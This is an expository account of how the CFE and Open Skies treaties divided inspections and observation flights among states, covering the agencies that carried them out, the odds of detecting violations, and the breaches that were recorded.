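Before the Soviet Union broke up, the eastern group had to divide its inspections among only six members. The Soviet Union had about 60% of the group's objects of verification, so NATO's formula would have given it about 60% of the inspections. It claimed only 50%, as the American officials note in the Federation of American Scientists commentary. They connect this figure with the rule that no state had to accept more than half of its quota of inspections from a single country. If every NATO member had held the Soviet Union to that limit, it could not have used more than half of the group's total. The Soviet Union's 50% share left the other five members with half of the inspections, although they had only about 40% of the objects.

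Dividing treaty obligations caused more conflict in the east than in NATO. According to an article from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, the Warsaw Pact members and later the Soviet successor states "fought lively battles" over it. Those battles concerned all the obligations that the groups had to divide, including the weapons ceilings, which probably mattered more to these governments than the inspections did.

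Eight successor states took over the Soviet Union's obligations in an agreement they signed in Tashkent on 15 May 1992. Moldova's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text in 1998 as *Convenție privind principiile şi modul de îndeplinire a Tratatului*. The agreement divided the Soviet weapons ceilings in detail, down to the number of bridge-laying tanks each state could keep in regular units. In a much shorter article on inspections, the eight states promised that their combined passive quota in the first 120 days would be no lower than the Soviet Union's had been on the lists it gave at signature, which was about 180 inspections. The Soviet Union's breakup therefore did not reduce the number of inspections available to NATO.

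The Tashkent agreement contained no formula for active quotas. The eight states agreed only to cooperate in inspections and to form multinational teams for visits to countries outside the agreement. Eastern Europe also had no equivalent of the VCC by then. The former Warsaw Pact members communicated with one another much less than NATO's members did, according to the Federation of American Scientists history, and their officers had been used to taking direction from Moscow.

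The economies of Belarus and Ukraine declined badly after the Soviet collapse, and the two new states could afford to send few teams abroad to use their inspection rights. They also had many units for others to inspect, so their inspection centres concentrated on escorting foreign teams.

The totals for the first 120 days also suggest that the eastern states left many inspections unused. According to NATO, all the treaty's members together carried out about 450. If NATO's members completed their planned 251, the eastern states carried out about 200, some of them perhaps in one another's countries. Based on the 1991 lists, NATO's members could have been required to accept about 380. On these figures, the eastern states used little more than half of the inspections available to them.

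Eastern members also inspected one another. Late in 1993 a few of them invited NATO countries to send guests on their teams, and in June 1994 the VCC agreed that western inspectors could join eastern teams visiting other eastern states. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the United States, France, the Netherlands and Belgium took part in many of these inspections in 1994 and 1995. Although the treaty had been designed for two hostile alliances, neighbours were now using some of its inspections to check on each other.

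### Opening NATO's teams and data to the east

NATO began to share its inspections with the eastern states in January 1993, six months after the treaty took effect. Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany had argued most strongly for this. The VCC invited the heads of the eastern inspection agencies to Brussels and offered their inspectors places on NATO teams. The ally conducting the inspection would still lead the team, and the inspection would count against that ally's active quota. The eastern directors accepted, and within months their inspectors were regularly travelling with NATO teams.

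Brigadier General Heinz Loquai, the director of the German inspection centre, recalled that former Warsaw Pact countries did not at first understand why guests were coming with the inspectors. He thought the practice was a good development, and Germany opened more than half of its inspections to guests. Guest places gave governments that could not pay for their own teams a cheap way to see a neighbour's forces.

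The history records 83 multinational inspection teams led by NATO countries between the start of 1993 and June 1994. NATO (1994) counted almost 200 joint inspections in the 18 months before September 1994. Both figures can be right, because a team could inspect several sites on one trip and NATO's count ended a few months later.

The allies also opened their training to eastern inspectors. In 1993 and 1994, 80 eastern inspectors and escorts attended courses at the NATO school in Oberammergau, Germany. Others went to a course in Belgium on monitoring the destruction of weapons. The eastern guests taught part of that course, explaining how their countries destroyed weapons, and the NATO inspectors explained how they would check the work.

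In November 1993 NATO offered the eastern states access to VERITY, its CFE database. It held the allies' yearly force data, information from inspection reports and records of destroyed weapons, and users could email each other through it at any hour. All the eastern states except Armenia and Azerbaijan accepted, and the enlarged system began operating in March 1994 with 28 of the treaty's 30 members. By mid-1994 it contained inspection reports from all the NATO and Eastern European members and all but two of the new republics.

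VERITY had no legal status, and no state had to contribute to it. But it gave most members something close to a common record, which the treaty had not created. A country that had carried out three inspections could compare its findings with those from hundreds of others. Each government still judged compliance for itself.

### The inspection agencies each country built

Every member had to organise its own inspectors and escorts. An earlier European agreement, the Stockholm Document of 1986, required each state to accept only three inspections of its military exercises a year, which a few officers at military headquarters could handle. CFE required much more, because even a country that never sent a team abroad had to prepare its bases, compile its yearly lists and receive foreign inspectors at short notice.

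Germany's centre grew the most. It had 65 officers and non-commissioned officers in autumn 1990 and 400 two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Besides inspecting the eastern states, it had to meet eastern teams at the border, take them to German bases and accompany them to allied bases in Germany. France set up a unit of about 100 people. Britain began with 120 and later cut that to just under 100. These agencies also handled inspections under the Vienna Document, a separate European agreement on military transparency, so not all of their costs came from CFE.

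The United States authorised 112 people for its CFE operations in Europe during the first 120 days. Of these, 47 were team chiefs, deputies, linguists or weapons specialists. The other 65 handled planning, communications, transport, administration and similar tasks. This staff provided seven complete inspection teams and part of an eighth.

Smaller allies saved money by borrowing inspectors from their armed forces. Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands each had a small permanent staff and called up trained officers when needed. Italy trained about 250 people, who returned to their regular units and took refresher courses before an inspection. It kept one team on duty around the clock in case another country announced a visit. The Netherlands had more than 100 trained inspectors, but fewer than 20 people in its armed forces worked on inspections full time.

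Russia placed a department of 10 to 16 people in every military district and assigned two or three treaty specialists to every division, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. These staff had to prepare 488 sites for possible inspections. A central inspectorate could have replaced many of the national inspectors, but Russia would still have needed most of these staff to host inspections.

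The many separate agencies practised together to reduce the risk that inspectors from different countries would apply the rules differently. Germany conducted more than 200 mock inspections and escort missions before the treaty took effect, and Belgium conducted 56. In August 1991 a German team with Dutch and French guests held a mock inspection in the Soviet Union, and a Soviet team visited Germany two weeks later. Through several hundred such exercises, the agencies gradually agreed on what the treaty's terms meant in practice and how an inspection should run.

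When the treaty took effect on 17 July 1992, they had still not settled some points, including what counted as the first step of an inspection. Canada counted the team's arrival, so its inspectors landed in Russia that day. The United States counted the notice, so it sent its notice that day, and its team was due in Moscow on the 18th.

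## How Open Skies allocated observation flights

The Treaty on Open Skies gave each state its own quota, rather than having alliances divide flights among their members. The treaty therefore had to set how many flights each member could make over every other. The rules are in Article III, and the numbers are in Annex A, *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*.

The United States first wanted a bloc-to-bloc arrangement like CFE's. France wanted quotas for individual states, and argued that some of the Soviet Union's allies might be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. The Soviet government sided with the United States, because blocs would shore up its position in the Warsaw Pact. According to *Open Skies*, a study by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the Budapest round of talks in spring 1990 showed that every party, including the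 Soviet Union's allies, mainly wanted to fly over the Soviet Union, and the American position then began to move towards the French one.

### Passive quotas and flight distances

Annex A gives these passive quotas for the states that negotiated the treaty:

| Flights to accept each year | States |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia and Belarus together |
| 12 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine |
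| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Denmark, Poland, Romania; Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (Benelux) together |
| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
| 2 | Portugal |

The annex has no formula like the CFE percentages. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) lists area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance as the factors behind the quotas, but the treaty does not show how the negotiators weighed them. Canada is about as large as the United States, yet it had the same quota as Germany, and Iceland had to accept twice as many flights as Portugal. Secrecy also influenced the quotas. According to UNIDIR, American defence and intelligence officials judged in 1989 that the United States could safely accept about one Warsaw Pact flight a week. The final US quota of 42 a year is a little below that.

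Under CFE, a government could lower its quota by reorganising its army into fewer units. This was not possible under Open Skies, because the quota did not depend on anything a government declared. The yearly review changed only which states used the flights.

Annex A also sets a maximum flight distance for each starting airfield. Flights from Kubinka, near Moscow, could cover up to 5,000 kilometres, and those from Vorkuta and Magadan up to 6,500. The limit was 4,900 kilometres from Washington, 1,200 from either German airfield and 400 from Košice in Slovakia. Denmark had separate limits for its home territory (800 kilometres), the Faroe Islands (250) and Greenland (5,600). The negotiators chose the distances so that flights could effectively cover all of each country, according to the American government's commentary on the treaty, *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

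The flight distances partly make up for the narrow range of the quotas. Other members can fly 14,400 kilometres a year over Germany, in 12 flights of 1,200 kilometres each. Over Russia and Belarus they can fly 210,000 to 273,000 kilometres, in 42 flights of 5,000 to 6,500 kilometres each, which is 15 to 19 times as much. But Russia and Belarus together have almost 50 times Germany's area, so the other members could still examine Germany more closely.

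### Who could fly over whom

Article III gives any two members the right to make the same number of flights over each other. A state's active quota, the total number of flights it may make, also cannot exceed its passive quota, the number it must accept.

Another rule prevents any pair of states from dominating the system. A state's flights over another country may not exceed half of its own active quota or half of that country's passive quota, whichever is lower. Russia and Belarus can therefore make at most six flights a year over Germany, since half of their active quota of 42 is 21 but half of Germany's passive quota of 12 is six. They can make one over Portugal. The United States can make up to 21 over Russia and Belarus, which leaves at least 21 for other states.

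A state can transfer some or all of its flights to another member if the country being observed agrees. For example, if Spain does not want to pay for its flight over Ukraine, it can give the flight to Poland with Ukraine's consent, and must then notify all the other members. The transfer may take Poland above its normal active quota, and it does not give Ukraine an extra flight over Poland. The limit of one half still applies, so a rich state cannot collect unlimited flights over one rival.

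### The first distribution

Annex A includes a complete first distribution of active quotas. To introduce the system gradually, the negotiators limited the flights over each state to 75% of its passive quota, rounded down. A quota of 42 became 31, and a quota of 12 became nine.

Ten states wanted a total of eleven flights over Ukraine, two for Turkey and one for each of the others, but only nine were available. The negotiators met all the claims by having the United States and Canada share one flight and Italy and Turkey share another. Germany, Britain, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Turkey each received one of the remaining seven.

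In return, Ukraine received six flights: two over Turkey and one each over Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. It received none over the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany or Italy, although all five could fly over Ukraine.

The figures for a selection of states show how uneven the demand was.

| State | Passive quota | 75% of it, rounded down | Flights over it | Flights it could make |
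|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 | 26 |
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 | 9 (one shared) |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Canada | 12 | 9 | 2 | 5 (one shared) |
| Poland | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Portugal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The whole list contains 89 flights, 37 of them over Russia, Belarus or Ukraine. Poland has one more flight than the 75% rule allows, and the annex gives no reason.

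No NATO member had a flight over another. According to Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, the allies had agreed not to overfly each other, at the suggestion of the United States. Hungary and Romania had to end their separate Open Skies agreement after they joined the alliance. In 1992, however, eastern states still planned to use twelve of the 89 flights to observe one another.

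The NATO agreement made flights over Russia and Belarus scarce. The United States had an active quota of up to 42 flights, and its allies had well over 70 more. But NATO's members mostly wanted to use them over Russia and Belarus, which had to accept only 42 in total. So the number of flights most allies could usefully make depended much more on how the members divided those 42 flights than on their own active quotas.

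The 75% limit lapsed when full implementation began, which Lindley's *Cooperative Airborne Monitoring* dates to 1 January 2006. After that, each state had to accept its full passive quota if other members asked for it. Under Annex A, members were to scale up the first distribution proportionally where possible, so the allocation agreed in 1992 remained the starting point for later years.

### Eight flights one way and four the other

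The United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, but Russia and Belarus received only four over the United States. Article III allows this because it guarantees equal rights without obliging anyone to use them. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that Russia and Belarus could have claimed eight flights over the United States. They asked for four, and spread another 22 over Canada and NATO's European members.

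Russia and Belarus did not have to give up flights over Europe to get more over the United States. They had claimed 26 flights out of a maximum of 42, so they could have claimed the other four U.S. flights as well. The numbers were still unequal in 2017, when, by Spitzer's count, Russia flew over the United States seven times and the United States flew over Russia and Belarus 16 times.

Equal rights also do not guarantee that both states get the flights they want, because each competes with other members for places in the host's passive quota. Ukraine could have claimed a flight over Germany, since only five of the nine possible flights there were taken. But Germany could not have claimed a second flight over Ukraine without taking one from another member.

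The first distribution also affects how to read the limit of one half. The treaty defines a state's total active quota as the sum of the flights it was allocated over particular countries. For the United States this sum was nine, which gives a limit of five after rounding up, so its eight flights over Russia and Belarus would have broken the rule. In an example about Germany, the American commentary instead takes the active quota to be 12, the most that Germany could have, and puts the limit at six flights over Russia. The negotiators must have used a similar reading, or they could not have agreed on the first distribution.

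### The yearly review and the timetable

After the first distribution, members reviewed the active quotas every autumn. A state that wanted different flights for the next calendar year had to notify the others by 1 October. Every state received the flights it had requested over a country unless the total requests exceeded that country's passive quota, in which case the interested states had to agree on a division. In practice, an informal working group under a German chair negotiated the whole distribution in early October, and the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC) then approved it by consensus, according to Spitzer.

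If members cannot agree within three weeks on the flights over a particular state, the previous year's distribution for that state remains in force. For example, if France and Italy both want the last available flight over Romania and neither gives way, the flights over Romania keep the previous year's distribution, but members can still change the flights over other countries.

This should have limited the damage from any one dispute, but members approved the distribution as a single package. When Georgia withheld its consent for 2018 because Russia wanted to fly over it, no observation flights took place that year. *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef 2020) treats consensus as a condition for any flights.

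Once they had their quotas, members had to avoid arriving in the same country at the same time. By 1 November, they could announce how many flights they planned over each country in each quarter of the following year. A host did not have to accept more than one flight at a time, and each flight could take up to 96 hours from the team's arrival. Members could schedule at most 16 flights over one country in a quarter. If each took the full four days, they would fill 64 days, leaving almost a month for bad weather and repairs.

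States that wanted the same dates had to consult one another, and if they could not agree, they drew lots. Under CFE, NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee needed the consent of all sixteen allies to settle such a conflict. States could draw lots under Open Skies because the yearly review had already set how many flights each would get, leaving only the order to decide.

### Two kinds of group

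States could also pool their quotas by forming a group. In one kind of group, members could trade active quotas among themselves, but each kept its own passive quota. The Western European Union, a defence organisation of Western European states, announced at signature that its members would form such a group. Members could transfer flights to one another for the current year by notifying the country to be overflown, whereas transfers between other states required that country's agreement.

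Transferring flights within a group of countries could have been unfair to countries outside it. In the first distribution, Germany and France each had three flights over Russia and Belarus, and Italy had two. If France had given Germany two flights and Italy had given it one, German teams could have flown over Russia six times. Russia and Belarus would still have had only three flights over Germany.

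The treaty therefore lets an outsider shift some of its own flights within the group. It can exceed its quota for any one member by up to 50%, rounded up. In this example, Russia and Belarus could make five flights over Germany instead of three. They would have to give up two flights over other members, perhaps one over France and one over Italy, to keep their total over the group the same. If an outsider has no flights over a member, it can move two there from elsewhere in the group. Russia and Belarus, for instance, had none over Spain and could have moved two there.

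The compensation is only partial, since Germany would have six flights and its rivals five. A state that still thought the group was restricting its rights could complain to the OSCC. Any member could already raise any issue there, but the negotiators spelled out the right to complain to reassure governments that worried about groups, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

Outsiders could also fly over several members in a single mission, which used up one flight for each member they crossed. After reaching the maximum distance for one country, the crew had to switch off all sensors until they reached the starting point for the next.

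Members of the other kind of group share one passive quota and one active quota. Russia and Belarus chose this arrangement. Any flight by either counted as a flight by both, and other states could use the shared passive quota over Russia, Belarus or the two together. The arrangement suited Belarus, which had no certified aircraft or sensors, as Graef notes. Every flight other states made over Belarus left one fewer available over Russia.

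Benelux also had a single quota, though legally it was not a group. Article XIV treats Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one state for most purposes, including quotas, aircraft and sensors. The article does not cover the OSCC, so each of the three kept its own seat and could block a decision there.

A state that joined or left a group with a common quota had to give six months' notice, and the new quotas took effect only on the 1 January after the first yearly review that followed the notice. The state therefore could not disrupt flights already planned for the year by joining or leaving.

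### Sharing flights and aircraft

States came to share flights regularly to save money. Two or three states could put their officers on one aircraft, and the flight counted only once against the host's passive quota. According to Spitzer, Ukraine took part in three shared flights over Russia in 2017, led by the United States, Canada and Sweden. Some small members never flew and took part only by receiving other states' flights.

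The treaty also allows a state to use another member's aircraft, and many needed to. In 2020 only nine states had certified aircraft with sensors, and one of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. Graef counts 57 flights that European states and Canada made aboard the American OC-135B aircraft between 2002 and 2019. The United States also joined 89 shared flights on European aircraft over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

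Ten states, including France, Canada, Italy and Spain, shared a pod of sensors that they could attach to a Hercules transport aircraft, so each could fly without buying its own set. The group dissolved in 2013, leaving only France and Canada. Britain, Germany and the Czech Republic gave up their aircraft for budget reasons, according to *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023). Germany had lost its aircraft in a mid-air collision in 1997, and its parliament did not approve the money for a new one until 2015.

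The shortage of aircraft limited how states could use their quotas. The treaty allowed flights of 5,000 kilometres from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, but the Swedish and Romanian aircraft had a range of less than 3,000. Most flights from there used the OC-135B, which could fly more than 6,000 kilometres.

Under Open Skies, the observing state brings its own aircraft unless the host chooses to provide one. The host's right to do so, known as the taxi option, came from a dispute at talks in Stockholm in the mid-1980s. Soviet negotiators insisted that the inspected state provide the aircraft and crew, because a foreign aircraft might carry hidden spying equipment, while NATO wanted inspectors to bring their own.

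Once the treaty was fully in force, a host that supplied the aircraft had to equip it with every type of sensor at the best resolution the treaty allows, unless the two states agreed otherwise. The aircraft also had to be able to fly at least half the planned distance without refuelling. The visitors' representatives can direct the sensors or operate them themselves. A host can therefore refuse foreign aircraft but must still let the visitors observe its territory. A state without an aircraft can still make a flight if the host is willing to provide one.

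### Sensors, monitors and pictures

Members could all examine one another's equipment beforehand, so they did not have to take it on trust. The treaty permits four types of sensor: film and video cameras, which may show details no smaller than 30 centimetres; infrared scanners, limited to 50 centimetres; and radar, limited to three metres. Spitzer explains that at these limits a state can identify types of military vehicle but not technical details such as a tank's antenna. The sensors must also be commercially available to all members, so no state can gain an advantage from secret technology.

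A camera shows finer detail when the aircraft flies lower, so whether it stays within the 30-centimetre limit depends on altitude. Before a new type of aircraft makes its first observation flight, its owner must present it to the other members for certification. Up to 40 specialists, with no more than four from any state, inspect it on the ground and in the air. They determine the minimum height at which each camera stays within the limit. During later flights, the host only has to check that the aircraft does not go below that height.

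This procedure slowed the adoption of new technology. Commercial survey companies began switching from film to digital cameras around 2000, but the OSCC did not agree on rules for certifying them until May 2010. In 2014 Russia became the first member to have a digital system certified. By 2020 members were still using only cameras and video, although the treaty had allowed radar since it took effect in 2002 and infrared since 2006.

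Suppose Canada wants to fly over Ukraine in its own aircraft. It gives at least 72 hours' notice before arrival and informs all other members at the same time. When the aircraft lands, Ukrainian officials check the sensor covers, which open only from the outside so that the crew cannot take pictures on the way in. They may then inspect the aircraft and ask for a demonstration flight over a calibration target. If they are not satisfied with a sensor, they can demand a higher minimum altitude or forbid the flight. A forbidden flight does not count against either state's quota.

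Canada must submit its route at least 24 hours before take-off. Ukraine has four hours to accept it or propose changes, for example because of bad weather, but the changes may not put any part of Ukraine's territory out of reach. If the two sides have not agreed within eight hours, Canada can cancel without the flight counting against its quota. The aircraft may not circle over one place or, with a few exceptions, cross the same point twice.

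Ukraine can put two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus one monitor for each station from which the crew controls sensors. The monitors can enter the cockpit, follow the radio traffic and record the aircraft's course and height. For short flights in a small aircraft, Canada has to take only two monitors and an interpreter, so states that have only small aircraft can also take part.

Both states also control the pictures. The crew may not transmit any data during the flight, and afterwards they seal the film in front of officials from both sides. Each state's officials can watch the other state develop and copy the film. The host receives a copy, or may choose between two originals if the aircraft carried duplicate cameras. Neither side could easily alter the pictures without the other noticing, which Spitzer considers an advantage over satellite images.

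Within seven days of leaving, Canada must send all members a report of the flight, signed by both sides. The report lists when and where each sensor was in use, so other members can request the exact stretch of film they want. A country with only two flights of its own can therefore obtain pictures from everyone else's. Every Open Skies member has a legal right to this material, unlike the users of NATO's CFE database. Only members have this right, and according to Graef, they do not share the pictures even with NATO or the OSCE.

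The OSCC needed very little money because national teams flew the missions and each government analysed the pictures for itself. National governments paid for the aircraft, crews and analysts. Germany contributed €67,720 in 2019, about 10.3% of the commission's budget, which implies a total of roughly €660,000 for all 34 members.

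## What the inspections could detect and what they found

CFE inspectors could visit only a sample of the declared objects of verification, between 10% and 20% in each treaty period. According to *Treaty Periods*, a page on the Federation of American Scientists website, the negotiators thought that there were too many sites to visit in the first 120 days, and that inspectors could judge a country's declaration without seeing all of them.

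### The odds of finding a violation

Suppose a country has *N* sites, *K* of them hold undeclared weapons, and inspectors choose *n* sites at random. If an inspection always exposes a violation, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

There are C(*N*, *n*) ways to choose *n* sites from *N*, and C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ways to choose them from the *N* − *K* sites without a violation. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that inspectors visit no site with a violation, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that they visit at least one.

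If inspectors visit 15 of 100 sites and one site is in violation, they have a 15% chance of finding it. If five sites are in violation, they have a 56% chance of finding at least one, and if ten are, the chance is about 82%. For a 95% chance, they would need 25 inspections if ten sites were in violation and 95 inspections if only one were.

Quotas therefore deter large-scale cheating much better than cheating at one or two sites. This suited a treaty against surprise attack, since an attacker would need thousands of extra weapons and somewhere to keep them. Koulik and Kokoski considered a country that hid a force equal to 10% of its permitted weapons at 1% of its sites. Each of those sites would have to hold about ten times its normal number of weapons, which Koulik and Kokoski thought other countries would surely notice.

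They also calculated the chance of finding at least one violation for different numbers of inspections, using the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of sites in violation and *n* is the number of inspections. This formula slightly understates the chance because it assumes inspectors might visit the same site twice.

| Random inspections | 1% of sites in violation | 10% in violation | 20% in violation |
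|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99% |
| 40 | 33% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The eastern states had 1,507 objects on the lists of February 1991. If NATO used its full share of challenge inspections in the first 120 days, it would have 256 inspections left for declared sites. If 15 objects were in violation, those 256 inspections would have a 94% chance of finding at least one, according to the exact formula.

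These odds depend on the allies sharing their results. If a tenth of the Russian sites had been in violation, the sixteen allies together would almost certainly have found several of them in about 100 inspections. An ally relying only on its equal share of about six inspections would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one.

Because the CFE quotas were percentages, the odds of detection also varied with the number of objects a state had. At 15% a year, a state with 20 objects has to accept three inspections. If two of its objects are in violation, the inspectors have a 28% chance of finding at least one. A state with 400 objects has to accept 60 inspections, and if 40 of its objects are in violation, the chance is above 99%. The smaller state can cheat at the same proportion of its sites with much less risk of being caught, though with far fewer weapons.

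Repeated inspections improve the chance of visiting a site where undeclared excess weapons are kept. If the weapons stay at one site and inspectors choose 15% of the sites afresh each year, they have a 56% chance of visiting it within five years and 80% within ten. But tanks can move, and an on-site inspection is "essentially just a snapshot of activities at that particular time and place" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). A government could also move surplus weapons out of a site in the hours after inspectors choose it and before they arrive, though it would risk being seen from above.

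### Using satellites to choose sites

Inspectors improve their odds if they know where to look. Suppose satellite pictures narrow the search for one violator from 100 sites to 20. If the inspectors spend all 15 visits on those 20, their chance of finding it rises from 15% to 75%. But if the pictures are misleading and the violator is among the other 80 sites, they have no chance. Making ten visits to the suspicious sites and five to the others would give them a 50% chance if the pictures are right and a 6% chance if they are wrong.

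Koulik and Kokoski recommended a mixture of this kind. Random visits also give an estimate of how honest a country's declarations are overall, which visits to suspicious places cannot do. Challenge inspections would always depend on some earlier information, because nobody had a list of undeclared sites to choose from. A state did not have to justify a challenge request, so it could act on secret intelligence without disclosing it.

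The United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could guide their inspectors. For most of the other 20 signatories, inspections were the only direct way to check compliance. Those countries could buy commercial satellite pictures, but in 1991 these were useful mainly for seeing infrastructure such as roads and buildings.

Satellites could not replace inspectors. The analyst Ivan Oelrich, quoted by Koulik and Kokoski, thought on-site inspection was too narrow for searching large areas but was almost the only credible way to check details such as a gun's calibre. The CFE treaty covered only artillery of 100 millimetres or more, so calibre could determine whether a gun counted.

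### How many inspections are enough

While the CFE treaty was still under negotiation, two American analysts, Strait and Sicherman, studied how many inspections of declared sites each country should have to accept in the opening period. Their paper, *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, is catalogued under a much later date, 2008. It treats the quota as the result of several policy decisions that governments had to make first.

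One consideration was the desired probability of detecting a violation and the acceptable risk of falsely accusing the Warsaw Pact. More inspections make both detection and false accusation more likely. If an honest country makes a mistake in its figures for one site in fifty, inspectors who visit 60 of its sites have about a 70% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. Governments that treated every wrong number as cheating would regularly accuse honest countries, but ignoring small discrepancies would let a cheat hide a few weapons at each of many sites.

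Governments also had to decide what size of violation would be militarily significant. In the example of 100 sites, 15 inspections have an 82% chance of finding a violation at ten sites, which might be enough if only violations that large matter. If a violation at five sites matters, the same inspections have a 44% chance of missing it.

Strait and Sicherman also identified a trade-off between better verification and the intrusiveness of extra inspections, and asked how far a country should rely on its allies' inspections. The quota depends heavily on the answer. A government that trusts its allies' reports can count their visits toward its own chance of detecting a violation, while one that trusts only its own teams needs many more inspections for itself. If every ally takes the second view, the host has to accept several times as many inspections.

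A quota can work even if it leaves a good chance of missing a violation, as long as it deters governments from cheating. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) put deterrence at the centre of verification design and described verification as a game between an inspector and the inspected state. In a very simple version, a government gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. The government can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, but only 20% if the loss is four times the gain, in which case even a small sample may be enough.

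The CFE treaty prescribed no penalties, so what a violator lost by being caught depended on how other governments responded. More inspections could not deter a government that expected no serious response.

### The gaps that analysts saw in 1990 and 1991

CFE limited the total weapons that each country and each group of countries could hold, but inspectors counted weapons one site at a time. If a country declared 90 tanks in a regiment and inspectors found 90, they had confirmed that entry in the declaration. They still could not tell whether the country had another 90 undeclared tanks.

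Tags could have helped inspectors prove violations. If every permitted tank had carried a tag that could not be copied, a single untagged tank would have proved a violation, wherever inspectors found it and however many tanks the country had. Sandia Laboratories in the United States was developing a tag made of reflective particles in acrylic, which inspectors could paint onto a weapon. The particles formed a random pattern that inspectors could record and compare on later visits. The treaty used special marks only to keep track of weapons awaiting destruction. Koulik and Kokoski suggested that there may have been too many weapons to tag, and that tagging was harder to arrange because the treaty did not monitor factories.

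The lack of permanent monitoring at production and storage sites was a gap. Inspectors could visit storage sites within the quota, but nobody monitored what left the factories.

The treaty also did not include inspection flights, which NATO's deputy secretary general called one of its significant omissions. The Soviet Union had wanted fairly simple sensors and pictures shared among all members, while NATO had wanted better sensors and less sharing. Koulik and Kokoski thought that accepting the Soviet position at first might have been better for verification, since members could have improved the sensors later. They considered flights most useful to countries without satellites, but did not think flights were necessary to detect a militarily significant violation.

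Some experts had wanted unlimited challenge inspections but accepted that this was impractical. Koulik and Kokoski conceded that a quota made it more likely that a violation would escape notice, but they thought a large violation would probably be noticed, given the treaty's other checks. They also noted that tanks moving between sites would somewhat reduce the odds in their table.

*Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Houser 1990), a study for the U.S. Department of Energy, found that both alliances, especially NATO, wanted the least intrusive inspections that would work. Neither would accept a long-term foreign presence. Houser expected that a second treaty with lower limits would need stricter checks, such as tags, ground sensors and inspection flights. The sampling formula supports this, because when armies are smaller, a smaller hidden force matters, and it can be hidden at fewer sites.

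### The inspections that took place

American teams made 44 of the roughly 450 inspections in the first 120 days, according to *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*, part of the history on the Federation of American Scientists site. They visited nine countries, Russia most often, and cancelled one inspection because of unrest in Georgia. Forty-three were declared site inspections, and the other was a challenge inspection in Belarus.

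The treaty allowed 84 hours for inspecting two sites, but NATO's timetable required each ally to fit its inspections into a 72-hour slot, so the Americans lost some inspection time. Russian teams had no such slots and inspected ten American sites on only two trips, which saved them a good deal of money.

Hosts could bar inspectors from entering a hardened aircraft shelter, but the inspectors could look inside and demand that the host bring out any treaty-limited aircraft. The areas that hosts closed as sensitive frequently included prisons, so not all of them held military secrets.

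*The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner 1997) records that members had carried out 2,351 inspections by 16 November 1995, the deadline for destroying surplus weapons. Western states had made 1,557 of them, and Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had made none. Quotas based on the lists of February 1991 would have allowed only about 1,700 inspections in this period, so the total probably includes many visits to watch the destruction of weapons, which did not count toward the quotas.

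In the 120 days after that deadline, NATO could carry out up to 247 inspections and the eastern group up to 254, according to *Residual Level Validation Period*, another page of the history. Zellner and Dunay (1998), in *When the Past Meets the Future*, put the total at about 3,000 inspections by 1997.

Wallner counts 47,424 weapons that members had removed from their forces by November 1995, or 95% of the required cuts. Tanks (18,295) and armoured combat vehicles (17,435) made up about three-quarters of the total. The rest were 9,349 artillery pieces, 2,096 aircraft and 249 helicopters. Zellner and Dunay give a later figure of 58,000. Members did not destroy all the weapons they gave up. Germany, for example, met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies.

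### Violations and how they came to light

Wallner reports that the 2,351 inspections produced no serious signs of treaty violations, apart from isolated cases, and that most of the information members exchanged proved accurate when inspected. But the exchanged lists showed several violations. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus were over their limits in November 1995. Russia had reduced its figures for the flank zone, the northern and southern border regions with special limits, by almost half. It left out the weapons of its naval infantry and a parachute regiment, and classed several hundred others as awaiting removal from the treaty area, a category the treaty did not contain.

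The American government had to report to Congress every year on compliance. In June 1998 it found Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia and Azerbaijan in breach of the treaty, according to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*. Twelve years later, the same five were still the only members it did not certify as compliant. The U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) certified the other 25, including the United States.

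| Finding | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan had 316 weapons more than its limits allowed in 1997 | Azerbaijan's own data | It exceeded its limits until 2000 and again from 2007 |
| Russia sent Armenia 84 tanks, 50 armoured vehicles and 116 artillery pieces that neither declared | A Russian investigation in 1997 | Still unresolved in 2010 |
| The former Soviet republics promised about 2,100 fewer cuts than the Soviet Union would have owed | Comparison of their declarations with the Soviet obligation | Still unresolved in 2010 |
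| Russia left out more than 180 armoured vehicles by marking them as ambulances | Source not given | Still unresolved in 2010 |
| Ukraine had 33 artillery pieces too many in active units in 2008 | Ukraine's own data | The excess fell to nine in 2009 and one in 2010 |
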